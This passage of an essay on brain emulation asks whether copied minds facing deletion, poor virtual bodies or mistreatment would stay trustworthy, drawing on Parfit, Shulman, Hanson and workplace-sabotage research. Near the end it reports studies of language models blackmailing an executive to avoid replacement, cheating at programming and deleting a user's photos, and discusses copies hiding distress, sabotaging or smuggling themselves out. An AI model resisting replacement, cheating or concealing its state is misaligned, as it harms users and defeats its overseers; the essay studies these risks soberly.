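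Wrong signals may be worse than faint ones. Todd, Critchley and colleagues (2024), in *A Feasibility Study of Floatation-REST for Fatigue*, mention research linking anxiety in autistic adults to a gap between how well people think they sense their bodies and how well they do. Similar mismatches may contribute to fatigue. A hollow body would create a different kind of gap, and a much larger one. When the engineer was frightened, her brain would signal her heart to race but would receive either no signal or the same steady beat as before. If Doane's theory holds for inner signals, the absence might not last, and she could develop something like a phantom heart. This is speculation, but it follows from copying the brain accurately.

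The sense of self also seems to depend on the body. Hruby and colleagues describe floaters losing the feeling of where their bodies end, and some McGill volunteers reported a loss of self. Both groups regained ordinary bodily sensation within hours or days.

Hormones are a separate problem, because they change how the brain works as well as what it senses. The glands that make cortisol, thyroid hormone and sex hormones are mostly outside the skull, so even a flawless copy of the brain would not include them. People with too little thyroid hormone often become slow, tired and depressed, and an emulation with none might too.

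These failures would affect trust in different ways. Constant breathlessness is distressing and might lead to breakdown. Emotional flatness might not bother the engineer, but it could make her careless if her caution depended partly on the sinking feeling she gets when she imagines a hospital losing power.

### The embodied-mind objection

Some philosophers think that a brain without its body would be a different mind, or no mind at all. *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory* (2017) defines the embodied-mind theory as the view that having a body is a necessary and constitutive condition for having a mind. "Constitutive" means that the body is part of what the mind is, not just a cause of it that something else could replace. The paper concludes that mind uploading and the embodied-mind theory are incompatible, though it regards the reasons as far from obvious.

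The usual reply, which Mandelbaum also gives, is to emulate the body as well. This answers the objection that minds depend on how brain, body and surroundings interact, since a simulation could include all three. It does not answer the objection that only a living organism, which must keep itself alive, can have a mind. On that view, the engineer's emulation might have no experiences and so be unable to suffer, but her behaviour would still affect the grid.

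For safety, the more useful point in the objection is that a brain is only part of a person. Employers trusted the whole person, whose hunger, tiredness and racing heart helped shape what she did. A copy of her brain in somebody else's body, or in one without internal organs, might not act as she would.

### What a good enough body would include

A good enough virtual body would probably remove most of the problem, but it would need more than realistic graphics:

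| Requirement | What it involves | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Matching speed | The body and its surroundings run as fast as the brain | Delays weaken the sense of presence in virtual reality |
| Agreement between the senses | An object feels as if it is where it appears to be | Mismatches make virtual bodies unconvincing |
| A familiar form | A human shape and viewpoint, at least at first | People adapt quickly to robots, but nobody has tested very different bodies for long |
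| Freedom to act | Speech, movement, leisure and somewhere to go | Locked-in patients who lack these are more often unhappy |
| Responsive organs | The heart, lungs and gut obey the brain and report back | Indirect, since nobody has lived without any inner signals |
| Body chemistry | Hormones, blood sugar and carbon dioxide that vary with sleep, meals and effort | Hormone disorders alter mood and thinking |

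Microbes also influence thought, according to an article in Gizmodo, though a model might need only their effects on the gut and the blood. Simulating the organs should take much less computation than simulating the brain, because the software would have to reproduce only what reaches the brain, not every liver cell. It is harder to know what the simulated organs should send. Linssen and Lemmens call the nerve codes at the edge of the body relatively simple and well understood, but their examples are artificial limbs and senses, and they say little about the nerves that carry signals from the heart and gut.

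The simulated body would also have to suit the person. A brain scan does not record the engineer's resting pulse, how her stomach feels before a difficult meeting or how her hormones vary over a month. Researchers would have to measure these while she was alive and check that the simulated organs responded in the same way. With average settings, she might feel persistently unwell and be unable to say why. Emulated mice could reveal the worst mistakes first, since a mouse that gasps or stops eating is plainly in trouble. But a mouse could not report that its fear felt weaker than before.

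## Mass copying and the prospect of deletion

In this case, the engineer has a well-made virtual body, human speed and colleagues to talk to, all of which she has lacked so far. She wakes at noon in her virtual office, and her manager tells her that she is one of 1,000 copies the company has just started from the same saved state. Each copy will review part of a large software update. At five o'clock the company will delete all of them, and tomorrow it will start the saved state again, with no memory of this afternoon.

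The afternoon itself could be pleasant. Any harm to her reliability would come from what she believes is going to happen at five.

### What ends at five o'clock

On the strictest view of survival, each copy is a separate person from the moment she starts, and deletion kills her. A duplicate who starts work the next morning doesn't save her, just as a murder victim isn't saved by having an identical twin. She remembers decades of life, but on this view she has lived for only five hours, and she loses all the years she could have lived.

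Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that survival in this strict sense is not what matters. He thinks we should care about Relation R, his term for psychological connectedness and continuity. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity means overlapping chains of such links. In his view, it makes no difference whether a living brain or a machine maintains them.

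Parfit's Branch-Line Case is close to the engineer's situation. A machine on Earth records every cell of Parfit's body and builds a Replica of him on Mars, but it damages his heart, leaving him a few days to live. He talks to the Replica, who promises to carry on his life. The Replica is continuous with Parfit as he was before the recording, but shares none of his experiences since. Parfit compares this to the effect of a sleeping pill he had really taken, which leaves a person awake for an hour but unable to remember the second half-hour later. Anyone who makes a decision in that half-hour has to write it down or it will be forgotten, and Parfit once found such a letter under his razor. Since few people would regard losing that half-hour as dying, he concludes that his relation to the Replica contains almost everything that matters.

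By this reasoning, the engineer loses an afternoon's memories and anything she decided or understood but didn't write down. The loss grows with the length of the branch. Parfit thinks that ten minutes would hardly matter, but that a Replica who had lived separately for forty years would be a much poorer substitute for survival. Five hours is near the harmless end of that range, but if the company ran her at 1,000 times human speed, the same afternoon would last 208 days for her.

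Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the obvious objection to the sleeping pill analogy, that the person who wakes up is the same person who took the pill. They add that even a good analogy would only show that we must treat the two cases alike, which someone could do by starting to dread the pill.

*Fission, sameness, and survival* points out that Relation R also holds between branches. The engineer therefore stands in Relation R to her 999 fellow copies, which might comfort her if the company planned to keep one of them. The paper treats this as a problem for Parfit, because a relation that holds so widely may no longer capture what people ordinarily mean by survival.

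The theory of branching identity holds that a stream of consciousness can split and continue in every branch that has at least half of the original mind's structure. All 1,000 copies would be full continuations of the engineer as she was at noon. But they become separate selves as their experiences diverge, and a branch that ends is a real loss. By the same reasoning, it is better to destroy a brain while uploading it than to leave behind a person who will still die. Before the copying, the theory could reassure the engineer that she will continue as somebody, but it offers very little reassurance at ten to five, when a copy is facing deletion.

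A person may also be more like a novel than like a particular copy of it. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract objects, in which case one person could have as many instances as a book has copies. He notes that this conflicts with the leading theories of personal identity. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, thinks that uploading loses the particular individual (the "token") but keeps the type, and that keeping the type may be worth losing the token.

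| View | What deletion does to the copy | What tomorrow's engineer is to her |
|---|---|---|
| Strict survival | Kills her | Someone else with the same past |
| Relation R | Costs her one afternoon | Almost as good as her own survival |
| Branching identity | Ends one continuation of the noon engineer | Another continuation of the noon engineer |
| Type identity | Destroys one instance | Another instance of the same person |

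Philosophers are split on much simpler cases than that of someone with five hours left and 999 duplicates. The 2009 PhilPapers survey included a question on whether someone survives a teletransporter that rebuilds them from new matter. *Who Are You?* (Carroll 2009) reports that of 931 respondents, 36.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival and 31.1 per cent towards death. In a 2020 survey of a broader group, 35.2 per cent favoured survival and 40.1 per cent death. When respondents to that survey considered replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 27.5 per cent favoured survival and 54.2 per cent death.

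People who think copying is death would probably refuse the scan, so emulations might hold more relaxed views than philosophers do. But one reason to volunteer is a strong wish not to die, and someone with that motive might take deletion especially badly.

The safety of the grid depends on how she reacts, whichever view is true. Parfit admits that his own view is hard to live by. He expects that he would be afraid to use the teletransporter, just as he is afraid when he looks down from a skyscraper window even though he knows he is safe. He writes in *A Response* (Parfit, 1987) that most people in the Branch-Line Case would consider their prospects nearly as bad as ordinary death. Rehearsing his arguments suppresses his concern about his own future for a while, but the concern returns when he forgets them. An engineer who had to keep rehearsing them all afternoon would have little time to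 review software.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Employers would have strong reasons to want copies who accept deletion. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He expects such "superorganisms" to be far more productive than emulations who each want to go on living.

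People work much better at some times than at others. An employer could save an emulation's state regularly, find the moment when she worked best, and start a copy from that moment whenever a short task came up. Once the copy had finished, the employer would delete her and use the hardware for a fresh one. For a longer job, one copy could learn the background first, and the employer could save her and start further copies from there. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

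A rough calculation supports him. Suppose an engineer who runs continuously works 8 hours in every 24 and averages 70 per cent of her best. She does the equivalent of 5.6 hours of peak work a day. A relay of fresh copies on the same hardware would do 24 hours, or 4.3 times as much. The gain would be smaller with five-hour shifts, because the copies would get tired.

The ability to delete failed copies would also make large-scale experiments practical. An employer could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best of them as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the emulations "cognitively impaired or mentally ill", and a few to make them more productive. These experiments could therefore cause breakdowns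 directly, whatever the copies think about deletion. The engineer produced by this process might also learn how many damaged versions of herself the company had made.

Shulman thinks that similar methods could produce copies with trustworthy motives. All copies of one saved state start with the same loyalties, so testers could learn about all of them by giving some of them psychological tests, putting them in staged situations, and inspecting their running software. Experience would normally change the copies, but members of a superorganism would agree to deletion before their values had time to diverge. At five o'clock, each of the 1,000 engineers has had at most an afternoon of experience since being copied from the mind that the company tested. Deletion would protect against value drift only if the copies consented to it, or at least did not act on their objections.

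Some people may already have attitudes suited to copying and deletion. Shulman suggests that a person who shares Parfit's view could treat deletion like a night of drinking that she cannot remember. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies took up her commitments. Training could strengthen these attitudes, and even a selfish person might want such training. If A is about to become B and C, and cares equally about both, she will probably get more of what she wants if B and C also care equally about each other.

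Competition would lead employers to keep making copies until wages fell to about the cost of the hardware. An emulation who insisted on a longer life could then lose her livelihood to a slightly cheaper rival. Shulman warns that the same pressure could force employers to adopt alterations that raise both productivity and the risk of insanity or changed values. Suppose an alteration makes copies 20 per cent more productive but drives one in 100 psychotic during a shift. Even if the psychotic copies produce nothing, total output rises by almost 19 per cent. Out of 1,000 engineers, ten would be deluded, and although the company would delete them at five with the others, whatever they had approved would still affect the city's residents.

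How often employers would face this temptation depends on how many alterations work. Hanson assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when emulations arrive, so only a limited set of alterations will be useful.

Indifference to deletion could be dangerous, because some human caution depends on the fear of death, which the fragility argument treats as a weakness. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its enemy in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of its own population. Self-interested citizens would regard that as a disaster. A superorganism of emulations could replace its lost members from saved states, so it would regard the losses much like an ordinary day's deletions.

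### Hanson's reply

Hanson doubts that employers would need such devotion. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he replies that brief copies of one central mind would innovate less, because there may be no easy way to merge what different copies have learned. Evolution has already adapted people to work in loyal teams, and he suspects that pushing them further in that direction would weaken something else, such as mental agility. A commenter on the post adds that shared values help only if they are the right ones, since a thousand engineers who each put their own survival first would have conflicting aims even though their values are identical.

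Hanson thinks property rights and contracts could provide most of the benefits. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy will start with certain resources and will end when it can no longer pay to live. He compares this to the situation of farmers, who have long faced starvation if their land produced too little. Employers would favour people who accepted such terms peacefully, but those people could still care about themselves.

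It is less clear that the copies would feel bound by the contract. Each of them remembers signing it, but Parfit's 1987 paper includes a case that suggests a way out. The police arrest his Replica, whom he calls Backup, for a crime that Parfit committed before Backup existed. Backup protests that he cannot deserve punishment for it, and Parfit thinks that most of us would agree. A copy of the engineer could argue in the same way that somebody else signed the contract. If she believes that she is the woman who signed, she may well believe that she will also be the woman who starts work tomorrow, and then she has little reason to break the agreement. So the copies who most fear deletion would tend to be the ones who could most sincerely deny having agreed to it. (Branching identity is an exception, because it makes her the person who signed and still counts her ending as a loss.)

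People might also sign too easily. If the company kept one extra copy running, 1,001 copies would remember signing, and 1,000 of them would have five hours left. When the engineer signs, she might be thinking mainly of the one that would keep running.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most emulations to be temporary copies that end after a short task. He uses the term "spur" for a copy that starts at the beginning of a working day and ends or retires by its close. He thinks spurs would do most of the work and cut costs by a factor of two or three, though employers would lose whatever the spurs might have learned. He expects emulations to regard the end of a spur as a part of their lives they have chosen not to remember, rather than as a death.

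In his talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson compares a spur's afternoon to a party that you know you will forget. You could think "I'm about to die, this is terrible", or you could think that you just won't remember what you did. He expects emulations to adopt the second attitude because it helps them get along. This is a prediction about which attitude would spread, and it could come true even if the strict view of survival is correct. It also depends on many rounds of selection, which would not yet have happened when a company first copied an ordinary engineer.

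This is in some tension with Hanson's older prediction, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), that competition between uploads would favour those who value life even when it is hard or short. Such uploads would gladly accept an afternoon of existence over none, but might be less willing to have it end.

### Does expecting the end cause terror?

The best-known scientific case for thinking that it does is terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s from Ernest Becker's idea that culture and self-esteem protect people from the fear of death. They predicted that reminders of death would make people defend their own group's beliefs more strongly. In a 1994 experiment, Greenberg and colleagues had American students write about either their own death or watching television. Those who wrote about death more strongly preferred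 the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. If a few minutes of writing can do that, an afternoon spent waiting for deletion might make the engineer side with other emulations against the humans outside.

But the effect may not exist. In Many Labs 4, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment at 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants. They could not reproduce the result, with or without advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory objected that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than the plan required. Many Labs 4 tested only one procedure, and it provides little evidence about fear itself, since none of the students was about to die. But the failed replication weakens one reason to expect that the prospect of deletion would quietly distort a copy's loyalties.

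*Dying Is Unexpectedly Positive* (Goranson et al., 2017) compared the blogs of patients dying of cancer or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, with posts by healthy volunteers who imagined being in that position. The patients' writing was more positive and less negative, and grew more positive as death approached. The last words of death-row prisoners were also more positive than the last words volunteers made up for them, and less negative than poems by prisoners on death row.

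This is a good reason to distrust anyone's first guess about how the engineer would feel that afternoon, because the volunteers were making the same kind of guess. It is weaker evidence that she would be calm, because people who blog about a terminal illness may be unusually composed, prisoners make their final statements in front of witnesses, and what people write is only a rough guide to what they feel.

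Time is the biggest difference. The patients had months to come to terms with death and the prisoners usually had years, but the engineer heard the news at noon. In her favour, she is not ill or in pain, and she will feel nothing when the computer stops between one step and the next.

The company could also give her more time by saving her later, and this timing may matter more than which theory of survival she believes. If it told her about the arrangement a month before making the saved state, and waited until she had accepted it, every copy would wake up having known for a month. If she never accepted it, the company would learn something important about her before making any copies.

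### Being ended by someone

Fear and resentment can each occur without the other here. If a flood were about to destroy the computers and nobody could move the copies in time, the engineer would lose exactly as much as before and might be just as frightened, but she would have nobody to resent. If she instead agreed with Parfit and were not frightened at all, she might still resent a manager who announced the deletion casually. If Strawson is right that resentment is a response to ill will or indifference, reassuring her about survival would not address her complaint.

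The research on dying people therefore covers her fear better than her resentment. Cancer patients usually have nobody to blame. Prisoners can blame the state, but it has at least convicted them of something and let them appeal. The engineer has done nothing wrong, and the company is deleting her because her work is finished.

The company's best excuse would be that it had no alternative, but that would be hard to believe. Hanson thinks that emulations could afford to save archive copies of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, so an employer could surely store each engineer at the end of her shift. Shulman's safeguard against value drift does not require erasure either, because a stored copy cannot drift. The company could also retire copies by running them slowly. If cost is proportional to speed, 1,000 retired copies running at a thousandth of human speed would cost as much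 as one engineer at full speed. But if 1,000 copies retired every working day, after 250 days there would be 250,000 of them, costing as much as 250 full-speed engineers. A copy might accept that expense as a reason against slow retirement, but she might also consider being stored in an archive that nobody ever opens equivalent to deletion.

A frightened copy would probably plead, stall or try to get a copy of herself out of the building, and her colleagues might notice. A resentful one could work normally all afternoon and approve one bad change at ten to five. The change would outlast her, and the company could not punish her for it. On Hardin's account, trust depends on an ongoing relationship, and hers with the company ends at five. The company could trust her in his sense only if she cared what happened to tomorrow's engineer, who would face the consequences.

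Deletion also limits resentment, because a grudge that a copy forms in the afternoon is gone by the evening. The company would not have to worry about anger building up over years, but it would still have to worry about rare reactions. With 250,000 copies a year, a reaction that occurred in one copy in 100,000 would occur two or three times a year on average, and because the copies are so alike, these cases might all occur on the same afternoon.

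### Rivalry among copies

Now suppose that the company will keep whichever copy does the best review and delete the other 999. The copies are equally able, so the result depends mostly on luck, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being kept. A conscientious copy who works out how to spot a subtle fault would normally tell the others, but this rule gives her a reason to keep it to herself, and perhaps to make another copy's review look bad.

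Members of a superorganism would not compete in this way, because they would not care which of them continued. Hanson expects all the copies of one person to form a "clan", whose members trust each other more than we trust our families and avoid arguing or competing with each other. Both predictions describe heavily selected emulations. Without that selection, similarity may not be enough to prevent competition. Two copies of the engineer would agree about politics, software and how to bring up children, but each might still want the single place for herself. And when one copy makes a sacrifice for another, she remembers what she gave up, while the other remembers the benefit. If the copies ran for longer than an afternoon, even a generous person might learn from this to help her copies less.

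Some losses would remain even if nobody competed. If each of the engineer's 1,000 copies called her daughter for ten minutes, the calls would take almost seven days without a break, so nearly all the copies would have to go without. Parfit distinguishes between direct concern about our own future and concern that derives from other things we care about, such as finishing a project or protecting someone we love. Tomorrow's engineer can look after the daughter, which satisfies the derivative concern. But each copy may also want to do this herself, and the 999 others have an equal claim that afternoon.

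Hanson's scenario includes some ways of making this easier. He expects emulations to base their identity mainly on their jobs, teams and associates, and to keep to one member of a clan in each social setting. He also thinks that emulations who can veto copying would feel more strongly that their existence was their own. An engineer working with seven colleagues copied from other people would seldom have to think about her duplicates, but she would be constantly reminded of them if she shared an office with 999. Identical twins are the nearest human comparison, but they have had different names, friends and memories since early childhood. Nobody has ever met another person with the same memories of the same life, so it is hard to say whether the engineer would find her duplicates a comfort.

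## Whether distress makes a mind less trustworthy

A thousand engineers who dread five o'clock endanger the city only if the dread changes which software they approve. Most people still do their jobs on bad days. But people often take the fragility argument's step from distress to bad decisions for granted, perhaps because everyone has behaved badly on a bad day.

Distress could lead to misconduct in at least four ways. The engineer might mean well but judge badly. She might care more about ending the feeling than about the grid. She might blame someone and retaliate. Or she might hide how she feels because she expects the company to alter or delete any copy that complains. Nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary people, so applying it to an emulation means reasoning by analogy, even if the emulation is a very good copy of a person.

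### Errors of judgement

Stress in the laboratory makes people's decisions slightly worse. In a typical experiment, volunteers give a speech to a stony-faced panel or hold a hand in ice water, and then choose between gambles. In 2016, Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled 32 studies of stress and decisions, with 1,829 participants. The stressed volunteers took more risks and made poorer choices, but the difference was only 0.17 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a stressed person picked at random would do worse than an unstressed one about 55 per cent of the time. A company could probably catch the extra mistakes by having a colleague check the engineer's work.

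Severe stress does far more damage. In a study published in 2004, Charles Morgan and colleagues tested 509 American service members who went through a mock prisoner-of-war camp. One interrogator confronted each of them physically, and another only asked questions. A day after their release, some of them tried to identify the two interrogators from a set of photographs. Only 34 per cent identified the one who had threatened them, while 76 per cent identified the other. They were trained and knew that the camp was an exercise. Remembering a face is a different task from reviewing code, but an engineer who believes she has three hours to live may well miss things she would normally catch.

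The type of error also matters. A reviewer can reject sound changes, which costs money, or approve bad ones, which may cause a blackout. Acute stress tends to make people take more risks, whereas people who have been anxious or depressed for months usually become more cautious and slower to decide. A chronically miserable engineer might therefore be more likely to delay work than to make it dangerous.

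Psychosis is a more serious failure of judgement, but its connection with violence is weak, despite popular belief. In the 1990s the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study followed 1,136 patients for a year after they left psychiatric hospitals in three American cities. In Pittsburgh, the researchers also interviewed 519 people from the same neighbourhoods. Among people who did not misuse alcohol or drugs, patients were no more violent than their neighbours. However, a 2009 meta-analysis by Seena Fazel and colleagues found that psychosis without substance misuse roughly doubled the odds of violence, while psychosis with it raised them about ninefold. Most people with psychosis are not violent, and alcohol would not affect an emulation unless someone simulated its effects.

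This is good evidence that a deluded engineer would probably not become malicious, but much weaker evidence that the grid would be safe with her. She could do great harm without a violent impulse, for instance by shutting down a substation to protect the city from imaginary saboteurs.

### Getting out and getting even

People who feel bad often do things they know are unwise because they hope to feel better. Dianne Tice, Ellen Bratslavsky and Roy Baumeister tested this in 2001 by upsetting students and then offering them fattening snacks. The upset students ate more, unless they believed a pill had temporarily frozen their mood, so that eating could not improve it. The same belief stopped upset students from grabbing quick rewards in a game and from putting off preparation for a test. The experiments were small, and other laboratories have struggled to repeat some of the best-known work on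 self-control from the same research programme, so the result deserves caution. If it holds, a distressed emulated engineer would be most likely to misbehave when misbehaviour offered relief. She might approve a change without checking it properly to end a long shift, or accept help from an outsider who promised to smuggle a copy of her out of the building.

An unhappy human employee has a more obvious way out, which is to resign. Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, studied what employees do both when they leave and when they stay. An American manufacturer of small mechanical parts had lost two large contracts. Instead of laying anyone off, it cut pay by 15 per cent for ten weeks at two of its plants. At one of them, the president spent 90 minutes explaining the finances with charts, expressing regret and answering questions. At the other, a vice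 president announced the cut in a 15-minute meeting, took one or two questions and left to catch a plane. A third plant kept its normal pay. Greenberg estimated theft from the percentage of tools and supplies that nobody could account for:

| Plant | Stock missing during the ten weeks | Resignations during the ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Pay cut, brief explanation | 8.9% | 12 |
| Pay cut, full explanation | 5.7% | 1 |
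| No pay cut | 3.7% | 0 |

Theft fell back when normal pay returned. Workers at both plants had lost the same share of their pay, yet the full explanation was associated with about three-fifths less extra theft. This fits Strawson's view that people resent ill will more than injury. But resentment doesn't explain all of the theft, because workers who heard the full explanation thought their pay was as fair as before, and more stock than usual still went missing from their plant. Some of them may have needed the money.

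Greenberg decided at random which plant would hear which explanation, but with only one plant in each condition, some other difference between the plants could have produced the result. The explanations also differed in several ways, including the rank of the speaker. Because nobody could trace a theft to a particular person, the study cannot show that the workers who felt most wronged were the ones who stole.

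Coviello, Deserranno and Persico (2020), in *Counterproductive Worker Behavior After a Pay Cut*, found something closer to sabotage at an American retailer's call centre. The company raised the sales targets that determined commission, so the same performance earned 13 per cent less. Colleagues on a fixed wage served as a comparison group. The sales staff took as many calls and sold as much as before, but customers returned more of the goods. Commission depended on sales minus refunds, so the returns also reduced the staff's pay. Their conduct accounted for more than half of a 28 per cent fall in their earnings. The company believed they were selling the wrong items on purpose, though Coviello and colleagues could not prove the motive.

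The call-centre workers who ran up refunds were less likely to resign, which suggests that leaving and retaliating are partly alternatives. An emulation could leave only if somebody arranged it, so a grievance that would make a human engineer look for another job might lead her to retaliate instead. But the retailer's longest-serving staff did not resign more often after the cut and raised their refunds only slightly. If length of service is a fair measure of loyalty, loyal people react only mildly to bad treatment.

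Employees also react to what happens to others. For *Measuring Indirect Effects of Unfair Employer Behavior on Worker Productivity*, Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues (2017) set up a call centre and laid off some of the workers between two shifts. According to the journal version, the remaining workers became 12 per cent less productive, apparently because they thought the layoffs were unfair. An emulated engineer whom the company had promised to keep might therefore work less well after the company deleted the copy at the next desk.

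Theft, refunds and slow work are much less serious than a blackout. The US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University published the best-known study of sabotage by people with the engineer's kind of access in 2005. Michelle Keeney and colleagues examined 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which insiders damaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. Before the attacks, 85 per cent of the insiders held a grievance, and 84 per cent acted at least partly for revenge. Dismissal was the most common trigger. More than half of the insiders had already left the organisation when they attacked it, often using access that nobody had revoked. A copy that will be deleted in a few hours is in a similar position to an employee who knows she is losing her job but still has her passwords.

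These percentages are easy to misread because the researchers started with saboteurs and did not count the aggrieved employees who did nothing. A grievance can be present in most cases of sabotage and still predict it very poorly. Suppose a million people have jobs like the engineer's, 300,000 of them hold a serious grievance, and 100 of the million commit sabotage in a year. If 85 of those 100 had a grievance, aggrieved employees are about 13 times as likely as the rest to commit sabotage, yet only about one in 3,500 of them does. The 300,000 and the 100 are invented, but any realistic figures would give the same pattern.

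One in 3,500 is less reassuring when there are many engineers. A thousand copies working all year would together do about a thousand years of work. If every copy had a grievance and behaved like an aggrieved human, the company could expect an act of sabotage every three or four years. It might not accept that risk for a city's electricity.

Espionage depends less on grievance. Katherine Herbig's 2008 review for the US Defense Department covered 173 Americans who had spied or tried to spy since 1947. Money was the most common motive over the whole period, and many of the later spies acted out of loyalty to another country. Some were disgruntled, but a contented person can also be greedy or change sides. Changing sides is closer to value drift than to resentment.

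How people react to bad treatment also depends on who they are and the reason for the treatment. *The impact of negatively reciprocal inclinations on worker behavior* compared Dutch public employees born in 1950, who lost part of their pension rights in a reform, with slightly older colleagues who kept theirs. Among those inclined to repay bad treatment in kind, the employees who lost out were significantly less motivated. UNSW BusinessThink's *Facing pay cuts in a crisis, employees focus on ‘greater good’* reports research in which employees who thought a pay cut was necessary, and later got their pay back, did not seem to hold a grudge, and their performance sometimes improved. A company cannot make this kind of repair to a copy who is run for only an afternoon, because it cannot give her life back later.

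### Hiding it

A supervisor who knows that the engineer is distressed can take her off grid work for a while. That protection is lost if she hides her distress, and people readily do so when admitting it might harm them. In 2008, soldiers of an American infantry brigade returning from deployment completed the army's routine health screening under their own names. Christopher Warner and colleagues then asked 1,712 of them similar questions anonymously. The soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often on the anonymous form.

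Pilots have a particularly strong motive to hide illness, because a diagnosis can end their careers. In a 2022 survey of 3,765 American pilots by William Hoffman and colleagues, 56 per cent said they had avoided medical care for fear of losing their medical certificate, and 27 per cent said they had withheld or misstated something on a health questionnaire. The pilots volunteered for the survey, so those with something to hide may have been overrepresented. Pilots are carefully selected, responsible people, much like the person a company might choose to copy.

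Distress usually doesn't lead to disaster. But in March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot who had concealed a severe depressive illness, probably with psychotic symptoms, deliberately flew an airliner into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators thought he probably feared losing his right to fly. Many depressed pilots have landed safely, so the risk can't be estimated from this case. But the case does show how a rule meant to keep unwell people out of the cockpit can discourage them from disclosing their illness.

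The engineer would have more to lose than a pilot. If the company responds to reported despair by deleting the copy, or by adjusting her until she stops despairing, she may not survive an honest answer as the same person. She may stay silent out of fear, without any hostility. She may still mean to do her job well, and may succeed for a long time. The company's records would show a calm engineer whether she was coping or close to collapse.

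Experiments on language models in 2026 provide the most direct evidence that changing a distress-like state can change behaviour. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that blackmailed an executive in 22 per cent of test runs in which it was about to be replaced. According to Goldenberg, amplifying the model's internal pattern for desperation while suppressing the one for calm raised the blackmail rate to 72 per cent, and doing the reverse lowered it to zero. Desperation also made the model cheat more at programming, sometimes while writing calmly, with no sign of desperation in the text. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) added a pattern associated with pain to a fine-tuned model, which then chose to delete a user's photos rather than do nothing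 in 75 per cent of trials, compared with none without the pattern. But the model also became less likely to press a button that offered relief with no drawback, so it seemed to have lost restraint rather than to be seeking escape. Insults alone never led it to delete the photos in 560 trials. When Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, asked models whether anything had changed, they almost never named the added pain, although a simple classifier could detect it. None of this establishes that the models felt anything or were concealing it, or that an emulation would behave similarly. The models learned these patterns from text, and the researchers set their strength by hand. The Anthropic study also found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the model's activity, whereas the engineer's despair could last for months.

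### People who stayed loyal

Some people remain trustworthy under far worse conditions than a pay cut. During the German siege of Leningrad, the staff of the city's plant institute guarded a collection of seeds and tubers that included rice, peanuts and potatoes. Several of them starved to death rather than eat it, among them Dmitri Ivanov, who looked after the rice. The staff protected the collection even though their employer, the Soviet state, had given them cause for resentment by arresting the institute's founder, Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940. He died in prison during the siege.

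American prisoners of war in North Vietnam are a more mixed example. Their captors tortured many of them, and the torture produced false confessions and propaganda statements. But of the 591 prisoners who came home in 1973, only a few had willingly collaborated. In the summer of 1968, John McCain refused an offer of early release because other men had been held longer. Later that year, he signed a confession after days of beatings. The beatings made him say what his captors wanted without making him change sides. That distinction is less comforting for an engineer who approves software, because an approval she gives under duress has the same effect as one she gives freely.

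Heroes are remembered better than people who quietly gave in, and most of the prisoners were officers with military training. Even so, such cases count against any simple rule that enough suffering makes anyone treacherous. Some experiments do too. Bernadette von Dawans and colleagues found in 2012 that men who had just been through a stressful public-speaking task were more trusting and more trustworthy in games played for money than men who had not. Later studies have had mixed results.

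Michal Bauer and colleagues reviewed research on war in *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016) and found that people who had lived through more violence tended to be more cooperative afterwards, joining more community groups and giving more in experiments. This was clearest in how they treated members of their own group. The prisoners in Vietnam were likewise loyal to each other and to their country, and they had no duty to their captors. But the people causing the engineer's hardship may also be the people relying on her, or may seem so to her. Hardship might strengthen her loyalty to the city's residents if she still thinks of them as her own people, but if a thousand copies come to think of one another that way, it could strengthen their loyalty to each other instead.

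### What Emma's makers do to her

The makers of an emulation could test how she behaves under strain by making her suffer. In Bradley and Saad's story about Emma, the company that made her, OpenMind, does this. Once her thinking is coherent, OpenMind checks that she pursues the right goals in ordinary circumstances. It then puts her through social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement, which she may encounter in her work, to see whether she still pursues those goals. At first she tends to become unaligned under these conditions, so OpenMind's engineers adjust her until the problem has mostly gone. They also let her believe that she has escaped, give her sham opportunities to copy herself or exterminate her enemies, and erase her memory when she makes the wrong choice.

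The story illustrates how distress might undermine trust, but it isn't evidence that distress would do so, because Bradley and Saad stipulate that Emma falters in their thought experiment. Emma is also a poor stand-in for the engineer because she begins as a blend of thousands of brains. There is no original person whose friends could describe how she behaved in distress, such as when her father died.

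Bradley and Saad are mainly concerned with ethics. They identify ten ways OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma: it creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, keeps her under surveillance, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political say. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning minds like hers, and that developers should wait until they have solved these ethical problems.

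All of this could be true even if Emma never harmed anyone. Bradley and Saad do not make the further argument that such treatment gives her a reason to turn against her makers. They come closest in the part of the story where OpenMind deletes Emma's belief that humans would be wrong to dominate AI systems, so that she will not fight back. OpenMind evidently thinks the belief might move her to act, but Bradley and Saad do not examine whether it would.

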